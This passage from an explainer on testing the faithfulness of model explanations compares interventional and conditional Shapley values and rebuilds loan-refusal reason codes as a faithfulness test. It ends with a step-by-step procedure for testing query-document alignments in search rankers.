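They also compared the two versions on linear models and found that the interventional one came closer to each feature's true contribution. But they defined the true contribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what the interventional version calculates for a linear model. The experiment therefore can't show which definition is better.

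### The case for real data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Training doesn't control how a model responds to impossible inputs, so two models can behave alike on all real data and still get different interventional explanations.

In one experiment, a network was trained on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

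Each version gives a correct answer to a different question. The new network no longer responded to the sex field, but it could get much of the same information from other fields. The interventional answer is therefore the right one for checking whether the network uses that field, but it could badly mislead someone investigating whether the network still treats men and women differently.

Another experiment shows how the interventional fill can create evidence. Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features, all noisy copies of a hidden value of 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. They trained a 100% accurate outlier detector and counted an explanation as correct if it ranked those five features highest. The interventional explanations were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and two-thirds at the highest noise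 level. The fill had combined features from different examples and so produced new outliers, much as adding black squares to a photograph can make it look like a crossword.

The conditional version has two drawbacks. It can assign importance to features that the model ignores, and it requires a good estimate of how the missing features depend on the others. For images or text, this means training another model, which brings back the problems of generated replacements.

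Two of Janzing's co-authors later tried to combine the approaches. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) keeps the interventional fill but discards combinations that fall outside the region where real data lie. It reports that the result depends much less on correlations between features than the conditional version does. But the method doesn't help in the two-feature example. If the tester sets x₂ to 1 and discards impossible combinations, only x₁ = 1 remains, so x₂ gets a value of 0.25 again.

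### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that which of the two versions is right depends on the application. An applicant refused a loan needs an explanation true to the lender's model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants one true to the data.

For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression model to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in this model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the log-odds of default fall when that feature is set to its average. The result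 shows what interventional values are useful for, but it isn't independent evidence that they are correct.

The biology experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a linear one that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared credit within each group. Switching to a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes gave a similar benefit in seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

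Chen and colleagues think explanations should be true to the model for most uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version for debugging and the conditional version for measuring how well a feature predicts the output on real data. The two versions agree when features are independent, but words in a sentence and pixels in a photograph rarely are.

Strange inputs are therefore not always a fault, but Janzing and colleagues' argument gives only limited support to masks and black squares. They fill the gaps with real values in unlikely combinations, whereas a mask token may be a value that never occurs in the data. A tester who uses a mask or black square still needs to justify the choice.

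### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to state those reasons. They divide a faithfulness test into the comparisons it makes, the rule for judging each comparison, and the rule for combining the judgements:

faithfulness = combination, over all comparisons, of the judgement of each comparison

They rebuild eight existing measures in this form. Four of them show how the choices differ:

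| Measure | Comparison with the original input | Judgement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in the score | One comparison, so its value is the result |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Score for the rationale minus the original score | One comparison, so its value is the result |
| AOPC | The input after each of several removals | Fall in the score | Average |
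| Prediction gap on important features | The input with noise added to the top features | Size of the change, up or down | Average |

The sign of sufficiency is reversed here so that higher is better for every measure.

Deleting two phrases of praise from the film review lowered its score from 0.7 to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A tester who uses this measure would have to justify deleting the phrases instead of replacing them, counting only a fall in the score as a success, and relying on a single comparison. If the score had risen to 0.9, comprehensiveness would have been −0.2, but a measure that counts changes in either direction would have given 0.2. Which measure is better depends on whether the explanation is meant to show that the phrases supported the label or only that they affected the score.

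Shanklin and colleagues argue that this kind of choice is unavoidable. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a heat map or list of words doesn't specify one. The claim has to come from how people use the explanation. They look for reasons in what the explanation is supposed to explain, the rules that govern it, and the purpose it serves.

This makes a test's assumptions easier to see, but doesn't show whether they are true. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether the choice of replacement for a missing feature is part of what a test is meant to measure or a possible source of error. The dispute about Shapley values suggests it can be either. Replacing an applicant's debts with those of an approved applicant is part of the question "Why was I refused?", whereas a black square is usually a convenient way to hide part of an image.

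### Reasons for refusing a loan

Their case study is a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining refusals. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares to the applicant.

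Shanklin and colleagues rebuild the bank's procedure as a faithfulness test. In each comparison, the tester switches some of the applicant's factors to the reference values, then records how far the risk score falls and what fraction of the factors named in the notice were switched. The tester then calculates the correlation between these two numbers across comparisons. If the comparisons are given the Shapley weights, the correlation ranks all notices of the same length exactly as the bank's procedure does.

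Shanklin and colleagues examine two of the choices behind this ranking, one of which is the reference profile. The bank's illustration uses a favourable value for each feature, at the 75th percentile, but they prefer a profile close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and help the applicant see what fell short. The official guidance permits their choice but doesn't require it. One of its example methods compares an applicant with people at or just above the passing score, and another compares the applicant with the average of all applicants.

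The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5:

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
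| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than changing either listed factor.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank this notice differently too. Replacing late payments and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, but replacing late payments and utilisation lowers them by 7, so a notice that mentions utilisation instead of inquiries scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only late payments and inquiries preserves 5.5 of the total 9.5, more than any other pair, so the bank's choice scores best on sufficiency.

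Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone is also an incomplete solution. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both seem irrelevant. The same happens when a document answers a query twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports using a reference near the threshold but doesn't settle how to divide joint effects.

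The rules do help in choosing between the two versions of Shapley values. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate to factors it scored. A conditional Shapley value can credit a factor that the model does not use, so it could put a false reason in the notice. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination may still need the conditional version, as the census experiment shows.

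### Matching the test to the question

A test of how a deployed model behaves should use that exact model. Basu and Chakraborty make this point when they compare ICE with F-Fidelity, which tests a fine-tuned copy. In such a test, whether a reduced input counts as strange depends on the inputs the model will receive in use. If people sometimes submit a half-finished query such as "Where is", a developer has good reason to study a ranker's response to it, but that response is little evidence of how the ranker handled the full question.

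A test of what a model learned to rely on should use inputs that resemble its training data. Otherwise the result may depend partly on the model's random seed, as Hase and colleagues argue. Complete photographs that differ only in their background are suitable, and so are inputs with parts removed if the model was trained on such inputs from the start. But real data can't always distinguish between two possible explanations. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model that uses x₁ and a model that uses x₂ give the same output for every real input. Training new networks doesn't help, because it measures what information the data contain.

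Finding which query words a document span answers is harder, because the tester has to change the query. The alignment measures of Kim and colleagues never use the score for the original query, unlike the measures that Shanklin and colleagues rebuild, which all compare an altered input with the original. The alignment measures therefore explain why the ranker accepts or rejects the Madrid document for the shortened query "Where is". That explanation applies to the full query, "Where is SIGIR 2022", only if the ranker treats the span the same way in both.

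One alternative is a model that satisfies the persistence assumption by design. Kim built one, called PAT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. PAT splits the second sentence into two parts, judges each part separately and combines the results. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two parts follow from the first sentence, then

probability that the whole sentence follows = p₁ × p₂

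Neither probability can exceed 1, so the product can't be larger than p₁ or p₂. If the whole sentence reaches a threshold of 0.5, both parts must reach it too. The product therefore follows the same logic as the strict checker, in a form that a neural network can learn.

PAT was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary BERT model on three datasets (79.3% against 82.9%, 87.0% against 88.7%, and 88.9% against 92.5%), but it was better at judging fragments. When Kim used both models to find the contradictory words in pairs of medical claims, PAT scored 0.414 and the ordinary model scored 0.248, where 1 is perfect. The comparison favours PAT a little because it judged spans of up to six words while the ordinary model judged single words, although Kim reports that longer fragments made the ordinary model much less accurate.

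This approach suits search less well. A statement often divides into smaller claims, but the query "Where is SIGIR 2022" doesn't divide into two complete questions. PAT's judgements of fragments also explain only PAT, not a model already in use.

### A procedure for testing alignments

A tester who has to work with an existing ranker can reduce the risk of a misleading result by following these steps:

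1. **Check the shortened query.** Run the ranker on the shortened query and the full document, and report how often the document no longer counts as relevant. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest a rate of roughly 85% for single-word queries. Their cases came from only 50 queries, so it would also help to show how much the rate varies between queries. A lost label doesn't show that the alignment is wrong. A surviving label doesn't show that the ranker understood the fragment as part of the original question, since it may have responded to a matching word.

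2. **Score the two groups separately.** Where the document is still relevant, calculate sufficiency and necessity as usual. Where it isn't, report the scores separately and don't count them as evidence for or against the alignment. The cases that survive may not be typical. They may include many names, such as "SIGIR 2022", and few question words, so a good result for them may not apply to "Where is".

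3. **Compare with random spans.** Choose many random spans of the same length from the same document, using unbroken runs of words if the alignment is an unbroken run. Beating them shows that the chosen span matters more than most, but not that it answers this part of the query. "Madrid" might matter for any query about the conference. The tester can check this by pairing the same span with the other part of the query. Removing "Madrid" should matter more for "Where is" than for "SIGIR 2022".

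4. **Repeat the test with a second operator.** Substitution is a good choice because its faults differ from those of deletion. The tester should check that the full document, with the new words added, counts as relevant to the new query. Kim and colleagues didn't require this, which could help to explain why a third of random alignments still passed their necessity test. If the two operators disagree, the results alone can't show which is right. Basu and Chakraborty suggest treating them as bounds, but the correct answer need not lie between them, because both operators can err in the same direction.
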